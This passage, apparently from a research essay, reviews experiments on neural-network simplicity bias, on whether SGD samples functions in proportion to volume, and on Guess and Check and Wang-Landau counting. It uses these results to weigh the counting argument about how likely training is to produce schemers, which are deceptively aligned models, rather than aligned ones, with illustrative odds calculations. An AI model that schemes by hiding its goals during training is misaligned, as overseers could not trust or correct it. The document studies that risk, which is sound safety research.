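Holmes's results depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the expected number of kinks between −1 and 1 is 500 if each weight and each bias is drawn independently from the same uniform or Gaussian distribution. If the weights instead form a random point in a 1,000-dimensional ball, with biases still uniform, the expected number is about 25, because a typical weight is then much smaller than a typical bias and most of the kinks fall outside the interval.

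Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, deliberately changed the strength of the bias by varying the standard deviation of the random weights. They again studied functions of seven bits, but used networks with ten hidden layers of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. When the standard deviation is small, the signals from two different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, and the network is in what physicists call the ordered regime. When it is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs seem unrelated, and the network is in the chaotic regime. The researchers raised the standard deviation from 1 to 8 and drew 10<sup>8</sup> sets of parameters. The bias towards simple functions weakened as the standard deviation increased, whereas in ReLU networks it barely changed.

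The group estimated that even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions had about 10<sup>25</sup> times the volume of an average function. But an average function has a volume of only 2<sup>−128</sup>, so each of the simplest functions still had a probability of around 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Finding a particular one of them would take tens of trillions of draws on average.

The chance that a random draw has a given complexity depends on the total volume of all functions at that complexity. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. At a standard deviation of 1, the volume per function falls roughly as 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets a similar share of parameter space. At a standard deviation of 8, the volume per function falls too slowly to offset the growth in the number of functions, and complex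 functions take up nearly all of parameter space. In the journal version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) say the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions, although the 2023 text called the distribution over complexity only "nearly flat".

Because of this near-cancellation, predicting how complex a random network in the ordered regime will be requires knowing both how many functions there are at each level of complexity and how much volume each one has. Counting functions alone would wrongly suggest that almost every network is complex, while considering only the volume of each function would wrongly suggest that almost every network is simple. If something similar held for schemers and aligned models, a modest change in how fast volume falls with complexity could reverse which class had more total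 volume.

The cancellation occurs only in certain networks. Mingard and colleagues traced the uniform *P*(*f*) that Yang and Salman found to settings deep in the chaotic regime. A milder version of the effect also appears with images. When the 2023 group labelled 1,000 handwritten digits with random ten-layer tanh networks, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 greatly increased the probability of complex labellings.

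Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared a wider range of network designs. They gave random networks two continuous inputs, computed the output at every point of a regular grid, and treated the result as a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that make it up (lower for smoother pictures), the average order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and its Lempel-Ziv compressibility. The three measures agreed closely.

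Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. Networks with GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU, behaved almost the same way. With tanh, sine or Gaussian-shaped units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. The number of units per layer made no difference. This agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues, who expected extra parameters to hardly affect *P*(*f*) once a network can compute every function.

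Residual connections and layer normalization, both standard in modern networks, strengthened the bias or made it more stable. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, brought complexity down to some of the lowest levels for every type of unit. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer to a fixed average and spread, removed the effect of weight size on complexity. But gating, in which the network multiplies one signal by another, made functions more complex, even with ReLU units.

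Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its parameters were the strengths and offsets of waves of every frequency, so random draws gave all frequencies equal weight, and the pictures looked like white noise. SGD could train this network too, but they found it useless in practice because it had no bias toward any level of complexity. The simplicity bias therefore depends on the network's design. They suspect that ReLU units and the other components became popular partly because they produce this bias.

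In transformers, attention favours complexity by multiplying signals together, while layer normalization and residual connections favour simplicity. To test the combined effect, Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, random weights. They supplied one random token (a word or part of a word), had the network add the most likely next token 100 times, and measured how compressible the sequence was. They repeated this with new weights and averaged the results over 1,000 sequences. The sequences were relatively simple, as Micah Goldblum and colleagues had already found. Replacing the GELU units with ReLU made them even simpler, while tanh or sine units made them more complex.

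The GPT-2 experiment is weaker evidence than the seven-bit experiment, in which each measurement covered the whole function. We can infer very little from a single 100-token sequence about how the same network would respond to other prompts, and always choosing the most likely token may itself encourage repetition. Many newer language models also use gated layers, which none of the GPT-2 variations included. Gating raised complexity in the small networks, so the bias could be stronger or weaker in current models.

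### What "simple" means in these studies

All these results support a bias towards simplicity in common networks, but they use the word for different properties.

| Study | What counts as simple | Functions measured |
|---|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues, 2018 | A list of outputs that compresses well | Seven bits to one bit; image labels, with a different measure |
| Mingard and colleagues, 2019 | Very unequal numbers of 0s and 1s | *n* bits to one bit |
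| De Palma and colleagues, 2018 | A label that survives many changes to the input | *n* bits to one of two labels |
| Holmes, 2023 | A graph whose kinks are few or close together | One number to one number |
| Teney and colleagues, 2024 | Low frequency, low polynomial order or good compression | Two numbers to one number; sequences of tokens |

These properties tend to occur together, but a function can have some without the others. For example, a function that copies one input bit compresses very well but has the highest possible entropy. Flipping that bit always reverses its output, even though any number of the other bits can change without affecting it. Whether such a function counts as simple depends on which property in the table one uses to define simplicity.

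None of the measures applies to goals. The goal of winning at chess takes a few lines to state, but a table of the best move in every position would be enormous, and irregular because moving one pawn can change the best move completely. By most of these measures, a player with that goal would count as very complex, while a program that always outputs the same move would count as perfectly simple despite having no goal. The measures also depend only on outputs, so a schemer and an aligned model that behaved identically on the training data would get the same score there. Comparing the volumes of their goals would require knowing how tightly each goal constrains the parameters of a network already capable of pursuing it. These experiments don't provide that information, because their networks had random parameters and were not pursuing any goal.

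## Whether SGD reaches functions in proportion to their volume

The bias of random networks towards simple functions matters for trained networks only if SGD reaches functions roughly in proportion to their volume. The posterior describes random draws that fit the data, but SGD starts at one point and moves downhill, so what counts for a trained network is

*P*<sub>SGD</sub>(*f*|*S*) = the probability that training on *S* from a random starting point ends at parameters that compute *f*

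The share of downhill paths that lead to a function could be much smaller or larger than the function's share of the volume. The posterior *P*(*f*|*S*) would then poorly predict what training produces.

In one simple case, gradient descent reaches functions with the same probabilities that the Bayesian posterior gives them. The model computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, both weights are drawn from the same Gaussian, and the only training example has input (1,0) and output 1. Gradient descent moves *w*<sub>1</sub> to 1 and leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> at its random starting value, because *w*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the output for this input. The posterior also fixes *w*<sub>1</sub> at 1 and leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> with its original Gaussian distribution. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof by Alexander Matthews and colleagues that covers linear regression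 in general. The match depends on the random start, because if both weights started at zero, *w*<sub>2</sub> would always end at zero.

For deep networks, there is a training method that samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough. Langevin dynamics changes the parameters at each step by

−η∇*C*(θ) + √(2η) ξ

Here η is a small step size, and *C* is the training loss plus a penalty for parameters that are improbable under the prior. ∇*C* is the slope of *C*, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term moves the network downhill on *C*, while the noise occasionally carries it from one basin to another. In the long run, the network spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

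SGD also combines downhill steps with noise, because every small batch of examples gives a slightly different slope. Smith and Le (2017) write in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if this noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction. But batch noise has more structure than that (*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, 2026). In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) analysed SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. With the right settings, the bouncing approximates the posterior around that optimum, but this doesn't tell us how often SGD arrives at one optimum instead of another.

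Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior. Even Langevin dynamics would need an unrealistically long time to do so, and SGD also gets the probabilities wrong on small scales, within a single basin. They find it more realistic that SGD's chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the whole neighbourhood around it. This weaker claim would be enough for an argument about scheming if schemers and aligned models occupied different basins.

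### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues estimated both probabilities and compared them function by function. Their main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units.

The group fixed a set of 10,000 training images and a set of 100 test images. They drew starting parameters from a Gaussian and trained the network with SGD until it classified every training image correctly. They recorded its labels for the test images as a string of 100 zeros and ones and treated that string as the network's "function". They repeated this a million times, drawing new starting parameters each time, and used the frequency of each string to estimate *P*<sub>SGD</sub>.

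Drawing parameters at random until a network classified all 10,000 training images correctly would have taken far too long, so the group estimated the posterior using the Gaussian process approximation for wide networks. This approximation gives an exact formula for the distribution of some outputs once others are known. The group required the outputs on the training images to be very close to the correct labels and drew a million sets of outputs for the test images. They converted each set to a string of 0s and 1s, with 1 for positive outputs and 0 for all others, and counted how often each string appeared.

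There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible strings, about 10<sup>30</sup>. The same few tens of them accounted for 90% of both the SGD runs and the posterior draws. For these strings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The group calls the two probabilities closely correlated, but its evidence is this kind of agreement rather than a correlation coefficient.

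A factor of ten is small compared with the range of possible values. Over half of all strings mislabel between 47 and 53 of the 100 images, and only about one in 10<sup>25</sup> mislabels three or fewer. Yet both methods produced mostly strings with very few errors.

The group ran similar experiments with other networks and data, usually with 10,000 to a million training runs. They tested an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, and several variants of SGD, such as Adam and Adadelta, that adjust the step size for each parameter. In some of these experiments, they reported what fraction of each sample consisted of functions that both methods had found.

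| Network and data | Training and test examples | Training method | Share of training runs | Share of posterior draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, digits | 10,000 and 100 | SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 45,000 and 50 | Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Three hidden layers, ionosphere measurements | 301 and 50 | Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Two hidden layers, digits with 20% random training labels | 10,000 and 50 | SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% |

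The film-review figures come from only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior draws, so many rare strings would appear in just one of the samples by chance. The last row, however, shows a real mismatch.

Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, gave a clearer result on photographs of clothing. In one experiment, SGD and the posterior both produced the same string more than 99% of the time. In another, adding max-pooling, which summarizes small patches of the image, made a string with only one error more probable under both SGD and the posterior.

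### How the training method changes the result

The posterior estimate doesn't depend on the optimizer or the batch size, so any difference these make must come from the training process. Mingard and colleagues found differences that are small on a logarithmic scale but large enough to matter in practice. With Adam on the digits, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for the largest batches reduced the error to 2.14%. These runs used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With squared error, larger batches gave better results.

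The choice of optimizer had a similar effect. With batches of 128, the error was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. When the group trained for 64 more passes through the data after the network had fitted it, Adam's error fell to about 1.7% and its function probabilities moved closer to the posterior.

The amount of training data mattered more. With 1,000 digits, Adagrad had an average error of 2.68%, about half the posterior's 5.29%, and only about 40% of the Adagrad runs reached a function that appeared in the posterior sample. With 10,000 digits, Adagrad's error was 1.14% and the posterior's was 1.61%, and Adagrad and the posterior matched much more closely.

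The experiment with random labels suggests that the match depends on large differences in volume between functions. Each function has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. If one function has many orders of magnitude more volume than another, its basin will probably be much larger too, since the other influences on SGD's path would have to be enormous to reverse the order. Replacing a fifth of the training labels with random ones reduced the differences in volume. SGD still found nearly all the large-volume functions, but about three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. SGD's average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

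Mingard and colleagues compare SGD to the evolution of RNA molecules, which tends to find first the shapes that random sequences produce most often. They think the RNA analogy may be better than Langevin dynamics because it doesn't require the search to reach a steady state, and most of their training runs stopped as soon as the network fitted the data.

For scheming, it therefore matters whether schemers or aligned models have more volume, and also how much more. If schemers had 10<sup>20</sup> times the volume of aligned models, the details of SGD might hardly matter, but if they had three times the volume, those details could decide whether training produces a schemer.

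### Objections to the comparison

Zach, who summarized the study for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the network's design explains generalization much better than SGD does. But he called the use of a Gaussian process "a fairly delicate affair" and doubted that it applied to real networks. A co-author replied that other researchers had used Gaussian processes successfully with large image networks such as ResNet-50. The study also cites a less favourable result by Florian Wenzel and colleagues, who estimated the posterior of finite networks by another method and found larger differences from SGD.

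The approximation was worst in the experiments with cross-entropy loss. No exact formula exists for the posterior in that case, so Mingard and colleagues used a second approximation, which underestimated the probabilities. They corrected for this by multiplying all the estimates for a dataset by a constant, which was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. Multiplying by a constant preserves the ratios between functions, but after a correction by a factor of 115,000, agreement in the absolute probabilities is weak evidence. The smaller experiment on film reviews with squared error didn't need the correction, and the estimated probabilities were of the same order of magnitude as those from training.

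The group also checked the result without a Gaussian process, using the small seven-bit network from the experiments on random parameters. They trained it on 32 of the 128 possible inputs, with seven different target functions. For each target, they drew parameters at random 10<sup>10</sup> times and kept the draws that fitted the data. The posterior and SGD probabilities were again of a similar order of magnitude. With cross-entropy loss, SGD produced the most likely functions at about twice their posterior probability. This is the cleanest evidence in the study, though the network is tiny and the targets had to be simple enough to turn up in random draws.

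Another weakness is the definition of a function as a string of 100 labels. A schemer and an aligned model that behave alike on ordinary inputs would have the same string, even if they behaved very differently on other inputs. Longer strings are impractical, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

The strings also provide less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would. The group found that each test image has its own error rate and that errors on different images are nearly independent, so multiplying 100 separate rates predicts the probability of a string. A few difficult images account for most of the errors, and SGD and the posterior have similar error rates on them. That similarity may explain much of the agreement across hundreds of strings.

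The tasks were also small and mostly easy. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an explanation of the research for the alignment community, notes that retraining the largest models hundreds of thousands of times would be far too expensive, so it is unclear whether the results hold for them. Mingard and colleagues thought that SGD itself might have a larger effect on tasks where networks make more errors.

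Agreement to within a factor of ten can also hide large differences. If two strings each have a posterior probability of 1%, SGD might produce one in 0.2% of runs and the other in 5%. Both rates would be within a factor of ten of the posterior, but the second string would come up 25 times as often as the first.

Zach noted that SGD differs from random sampling because it typically stops at the edge of the region where the network fits the data, whereas random draws can land anywhere inside it. He didn't consider this a serious problem, because in high dimensions most of a region's volume is near its edge. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, the outermost 1% of the radius contains more than 99.99% of the volume. The study's author added that training for longer, which should take SGD further inside, made little difference.

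Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, pointed out that SGD exhibits double descent, while random sampling would not. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. Shah thought this difference was compatible with the claim that most of the bias comes from the network's design and initialization.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoided the infinite-width approximation by using networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. Such a network has finitely many weight settings, so a volume is a count of settings. The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights and sorted digits or photographs of clothing into ten classes.

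To estimate the counts, the researchers ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. A penalty makes the walk less likely to move to a combination of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the size of the penalty on each combination shows how many weight settings produce that combination. The largest runs took more than three weeks.

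They then compared the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data with the accuracy gradient training achieved. The results for their basic network on digits were as follows.

| Training images | Random setting that fits the data | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Across three networks and two datasets, SGD's lead fell from 17–27 percentage points with 30 images to 7–12 points with 600, although it grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases. The overall trend agrees with what Mingard and colleagues found when they increased the number of digits from 1,000 to 10,000.

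A seven-point lead is large here because the number of settings falls off very quickly on either side of the most common accuracy, so random draws would hardly ever match SGD's average. In these networks, SGD was far from sampling in proportion to volume, even with 600 images. But the training sets were tiny, and practical networks don't restrict their weights to two values. The comparison is also of overall accuracy, not the probability of each function.

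Another doubt about Gaussian processes is that they leave out feature learning. The hidden layers of a standard infinitely wide network keep essentially the random features they started with, while those of practical networks adapt to the data. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) weakens this objection for networks with one hidden layer by showing that they can learn features while their predictions still match those of a Gaussian process with a rescaled prior. However, that result is about the posterior, not SGD. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* covers a wider range of networks, but it treats the posterior as the end state of Langevin training, so its conclusions apply to SGD only to the extent that SGD behaves like Langevin training.

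### Path dependence and accessibility

Training is path-dependent if its early steps affect which solution it reaches. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical paper on how attention layers learn to copy, describes one way this can happen. If Langevin training runs forever and the noise is then reduced to zero, the starting point doesn't affect the result. But if the noise is zero from the beginning, training can get stuck in a state that depends on where it started. Real training has some noise and limited time, so it could resemble either case.

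Hubinger made path dependence central to his 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* If path dependence is high, different training runs can produce very different models, so one has to ask which intermediate steps lead to scheming. If it is low, similar runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after further training on the same data, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail at random with identical settings. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network learns an exact rule for arithmetic long after training begins, and the work of Mingard and colleagues. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but said that both were "still very live possibilities" and that intermediate cases were possible.

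The study supports a link between SGD and volume more directly than it supports low path dependence. In the linear model above, the final value of *w*<sub>2</sub> depends entirely on its starting value, yet its distribution over many runs matches the posterior exactly. Conversely, differences between runs don't show that SGD ignores volume, because random draws from the posterior also differ from one another. The counting argument depends on whether SGD reaches schemers more or less often than their volume implies.

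One can express this with an accessibility factor for each class of models:

α(*A*) = *P*<sub>SGD</sub>(*A*|*S*) / *P*(*A*|*S*)

An accessibility factor of 1 means SGD reaches the class exactly as often as its volume predicts. The odds that training produces a schemer rather than an aligned model equal the ratio of the two classes' volumes multiplied by the ratio of their accessibility factors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that schemers fill 80% of the volume that fits the training data and aligned models fill 20%. Suppose also that in 90% of runs the network acquires the intended goal before it understands that it is in training, that three quarters of those runs keep the goal, and that all other runs produce schemers. Training then produces an aligned model in 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% of runs and a schemer in 32.5%. The accessibility factor is about 3.4 for aligned models and 0.41 for schemers,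 so the odds change from four to one in favour of a schemer to about two to one against. If the network acquired the intended goal first in only 10% of runs, the odds would be about twelve to one in favour of a schemer.

The digit experiment gives a rough idea of how large such corrections might be. If every accessibility factor lies between 1/10 and 10, the ratio of two factors lies between 1/100 and 100. A volume ratio of a thousand to one, as in the example based on Hubinger's bit-counting, would still leave odds of at least ten to one. A ratio of four to one could become anything from 25 to 1 against a schemer to 400 to 1 in favour.

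It is uncertain whether the same limits hold for schemers, because the experiment measured strings of labels, not kinds of goal. Across a large class of functions, deviations from proportionality would mostly average out if they were unrelated from one function to the next, but not if all the members shared a trait that made them harder or easier to reach. Schemers may share such a trait, since each has to understand that it is in training before scheming can improve its reward.

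## Whether randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalize

When the training set has only a few dozen images, researchers can sample the posterior without a Gaussian process approximation. They draw all of a network's parameters at random, discard the network if it misclassifies any training example, and otherwise measure its accuracy on new data. This procedure, usually called Guess and Check, uses no gradients, so any accuracy the surviving networks have on new data comes from the network's design and the distribution its parameters are drawn from.

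Guess and Check tests the volume hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks generalize, whatever method finds them, because solutions that generalize well fill most of the low-loss region. If it is true, randomly drawn networks that fit the data should do about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. If they do much worse, SGD must be finding solutions that are rare among those that fit, and a class's share of parameter space would then be a poor guide to how often training produces it.

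Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) presented an early version of the idea in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained the same image network with eleven gradient-based optimizers and two gradient-free ones. All thirteen generalized far better than a linear model, which suggested that the shape of the loss function matters a great deal regardless of the optimizer. But a gradient-free optimizer can still be biased toward some solutions, whereas Guess and Check's only bias comes from the distribution it draws from.

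### Why the method needs tiny training sets

If a random draw fits the training set *S* with probability *P*(*S*), the chance that the first success comes on draw number *k* is

(1 − *P*(*S*))<sup>*k*−1</sup> *P*(*S*)

and the average value of *k* is 1/*P*(*S*). For the threshold unit with 27 settings, 15 settings fitted the two training examples, so Guess and Check would need 27/15 = 1.8 draws on average. The cost rises steeply with more examples. If a random network's labels were like coin flips, 16 examples from two classes would take 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 draws on average, and 32 examples would take about 4.3 billion. With ten classes, 30 examples would take 10<sup>30</sup>.

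Random networks can take more or fewer draws than coin flips to fit the same data. Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that a random network may give nearly every image the same label, which makes it less likely than a coin to fit a small set with equal numbers of both classes. The bias towards simple functions, however, raises *P*(*S*) when the correct labels follow a simple pattern. Peleg and Hein mostly used 32 images or fewer, but for the digits 0 and 7, which are easy to tell apart, they managed 128, which would have taken more than 10<sup>38</sup> draws with coin flips.

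A short calculation shows when one should expect the surviving networks to generalize. Suppose that the correct function has volume *p*. It fits every training set, so *P*(*S*) is at least *p*. A function that gets at least a fraction ε of new inputs wrong fits *n* random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Averaged over training sets, the probability that Guess and Check returns such a function is therefore at most

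(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / *p*

If *p* is 2<sup>−100</sup> and there are 1,000 examples, the chance of getting an error of 10% or more is below one in a quadrillion. With 16 examples, the formula gives a number far above 1, which puts no limit on that chance. Pakman and colleagues credit this kind of reasoning to Buzaglo and colleagues and to Yakir Berchenko, a member of their own group. They describe Guess and Check as effectively choosing from a list of about 1/*p* functions, however many parameters the network has.

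When the correct function is too rare to turn up in random draws, researchers can run Guess and Check only on a small training set, where the theory gives the least reason to expect generalization. A poor result with 16 images is therefore weak evidence about how well randomly drawn networks that fit 16,000 would generalize.

### An apparent match between random draws and SGD

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran Guess and Check on two classes of handwritten digits with 16 training images. They also tried other gradient-free methods, which let them use up to 1,000 images. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples, and concluded that the loss landscape can explain generalization without any special bias in gradient descent. Tom Goldstein, whose experiment with deliberately bad networks Belrose and Pope had described,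 was a coauthor.

For the comparison with SGD, Chiang and colleagues sorted networks into bins with similar training losses and compared accuracies within each bin. Two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still have different losses, because the usual loss also depends on confidence. According to their slides, SGD would have done much better without the binning.

If a ReLU network already classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number can lower its loss by making it more confident, without changing the labels it predicts. The group therefore divided each network's output by a measure of the size of its weights before comparing losses.

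Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced much of the match between random draws and SGD to the starting parameters. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from −1 to 1, a much larger range than usual. A network with such large weights becomes very confident as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, so its loss is low, its gradients are tiny, and SGD practically stops. The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check, because rescaling a whole layer of a ReLU network without bias parameters never changes which class it predicts.

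Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks each from SGD and Guess and Check that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. They used LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, and tested each network on about 2,000 new images. With the large starting weights, SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy and Guess and Check networks averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3%, while the Guess and Check average hardly changed.

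Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from 500 networks found by Guess and Check. These networks already classified all the training images correctly, but training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. SGD continues to lower the loss after a network stops making training errors, and in these experiments this moved the networks into a smaller part of the fitting region with higher test accuracy. They conclude that the best solutions take up only a small share of the volume that fits the training data.

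If all functions that fit the 16 images were equally likely, average accuracy on new images would be 50%, as the overfitting parody predicts. Randomly drawn parameters that fit the images gave nearly 83%, so volume accounts for most of SGD's improvement over guessing. SGD's networks made almost four fifths fewer errors than the random draws. The volume hypothesis is partly right here, because the typical solution generalizes fairly well but SGD's solutions are much better than typical.

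### Separating the effects of design and training

Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the network. They attribute the effect to the network's design if it is the same for random draws and SGD, and to a bias in SGD if it occurs only with SGD. They tested a plain network of fully connected layers, LeNet, and a small residual network on pairs of digits and on pairs of classes from a set of colour photographs, such as birds and ships.

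Making the networks wider, with more units in each layer, improved SGD's accuracy in every case. The accuracy of random draws stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement for the narrower versions of LeNet on photographs. For digits, the probability that a random draw fitted the training data also stayed about the same as LeNet grew from 269 to 43,746 parameters. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. In wider networks, SGD found solutions with a larger margin, so an image had to change more before the network changed its label.

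Adding layers had the opposite effect. Random draws that fit the data became rarer and less accurate. SGD either got worse or stayed the same, depending on the network and the task. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the design of deeper networks, at least when there are few training examples. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well with enough data. They suspect that random draws from deep networks would also do well with enough data, but checking would have taken too much computation.

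Normalizing the loss differently can reverse the apparent effect of width. Chiang and colleagues reported that, among networks with similar losses, randomly drawn networks were more accurate when they were wider. Peleg and Hein got the same result with that group's normalization. But when they instead divided each network's output by how steeply it changed as the image changed, accuracy among networks with similar losses fell as width increased. They therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy over all networks that fit the data, which requires no normalization.

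### What one can prove about width and depth

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved theorems about a much simpler model called matrix factorization. Its parameters are the entries of several matrices, which the model multiplies together to get a single table of numbers. The training data reveal some information about the correct table, such as a few of its entries, and the model has to recover the rest. Width is the size of the inner matrices and depth is how many of them there are. The theorems also cover versions that apply a nonlinear function between the multiplications.

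The group proved that Guess and Check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases, and experiments confirmed both effects. They believe the width result is the first case in a standard model where Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent.

A table with two rows and two columns illustrates both effects. Suppose the first row is (1, 2) and the second is (3, x), where x is unknown. If the correct table has rank one, each row is a multiple of the other, so x must be 6.

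In a very wide model with independent random weights, each entry of the product is a sum of many small random terms. The entries behave like independent draws from a Gaussian, so knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. Guess and Check redraws the weights until the three known entries match closely, but the fourth is still random and averages zero. Gradient descent that starts from small weights tends to find low-rank tables, in which the missing entry depends on the other three.

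Increasing depth has a different effect because multiplying many random matrices of fixed width stretches some directions far more than others. After enough multiplications, one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. Draws that match the entries 1, 2 and 3 will then usually have a last entry close to 6.

These explanations depend on the correct table having low rank. If the correct last entry were −4, a deep model's bias toward rank one would produce the wrong answer. The width result also doesn't carry over directly to networks that classify images. A very wide ReLU network still tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so the training labels still help predict the labels of new images. This may be why Peleg and Hein saw no decline in wider networks.

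### Counting solutions without having to draw them

Pakman and colleagues count weight settings in binary networks to test larger training sets than Guess and Check can handle. They write *g*(*A*, *Q*) for the number of settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*, and look for the value of *Q* at which *g* is largest when training accuracy is perfect.

Their random walk follows the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy level. The penalty on each pair (*A*, *Q*), or cell, is the current estimate of *g* for that cell. Every estimate starts at 1, and the algorithm repeats the following steps.

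1. Choose a few weights at random (usually between three and nine) and propose flipping their signs.
2. Work out the training and test accuracy of the proposed setting, (*A*′, *Q*′).
3. Accept the move with probability min(1, *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′)), using the current estimates of *g*. If the move fails, stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate for the cell where the walk now stands by a factor *f*, and add one to a count of visits to that cell.

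The factor *f* starts at *e*, about 2.72. Whenever all cells have had roughly the same number of visits, the algorithm clears the counts and replaces *f* with its square root, so the corrections get smaller as the run goes on. The group stopped when the logarithm of *f* had fallen from 1 to 2<sup>−17</sup>, or about 0.000008.

If one cell contains a thousand settings and another contains only one, a walk that accepted every proposal would spend about a thousand times as long in the larger cell. The Wang-Landau walk spends equal time in both only when its estimate for the larger cell is a thousand times its estimate for the smaller one, which is the right ratio.

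A single walk can take extremely long to cover a wide range of accuracies, so the group used Replica Exchange Wang-Landau, in which several walks cover overlapping ranges at the same time and occasionally swap weight settings where their ranges overlap. The researchers then joined the walks' estimates by matching them in the overlaps. In the most demanding case, each walk made nearly a billion steps. By comparison, guessing the labels of 600 images in ten classes at random would take 10<sup>600</sup> attempts.

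The table shows how far the accuracy of gradient-trained networks exceeded the most common accuracy among parameter settings that fit all the training images. Here the group used gradient descent on the full training set at every step, instead of on small batches as in SGD.

| Data and network | Lead with 30 images | Lead with 300 images | Lead with 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, basic network | 30.2 points | 16.6 | 13.5 |
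| Digits, deeper network | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Digits, wider network | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Clothing, basic network | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Clothing, deeper network | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Clothing, wider network | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Full-batch descent was more accurate on average than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although the gap was often small relative to the variation between runs. Gradient descent's advantage over random settings therefore doesn't seem to come from the noise of small batches. It may come from the method for training binary weights, which adjusts underlying real-valued weights and uses their signs in the network. This method searches a different space from the one the random walk explores.

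Pakman and colleagues interpret training's shrinking lead as evidence that volume matters more as data accumulate. With few images, the parameter settings that fit them vary widely in test accuracy, and training finds unusually good ones. As more images are added, the accuracies concentrate in a narrower range, and a typical setting that fits comes closer to what training achieves.

The gap could be shrinking partly because both methods improve with more data, which leaves less room for a difference. The ratio of their error rates grows for all three networks on digits and falls for all three on clothing. For the basic network on digits, a typical random setting makes about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, that network's ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. So on digits, the advantage of gradient training shrinks when measured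 as the difference between error rates but grows when measured as their ratio.

The counts are also incomplete because, to save time, the group measured a range of only ten percentage points of test accuracy around the most common value. Where gradient training leads by more than ten points, its average lies outside that range, so the group didn't measure how rare such good settings are. Settings that match gradient training's average could even become rarer as its lead shrinks, because the curves also become narrower.

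### A conflicting result from molecular simulation

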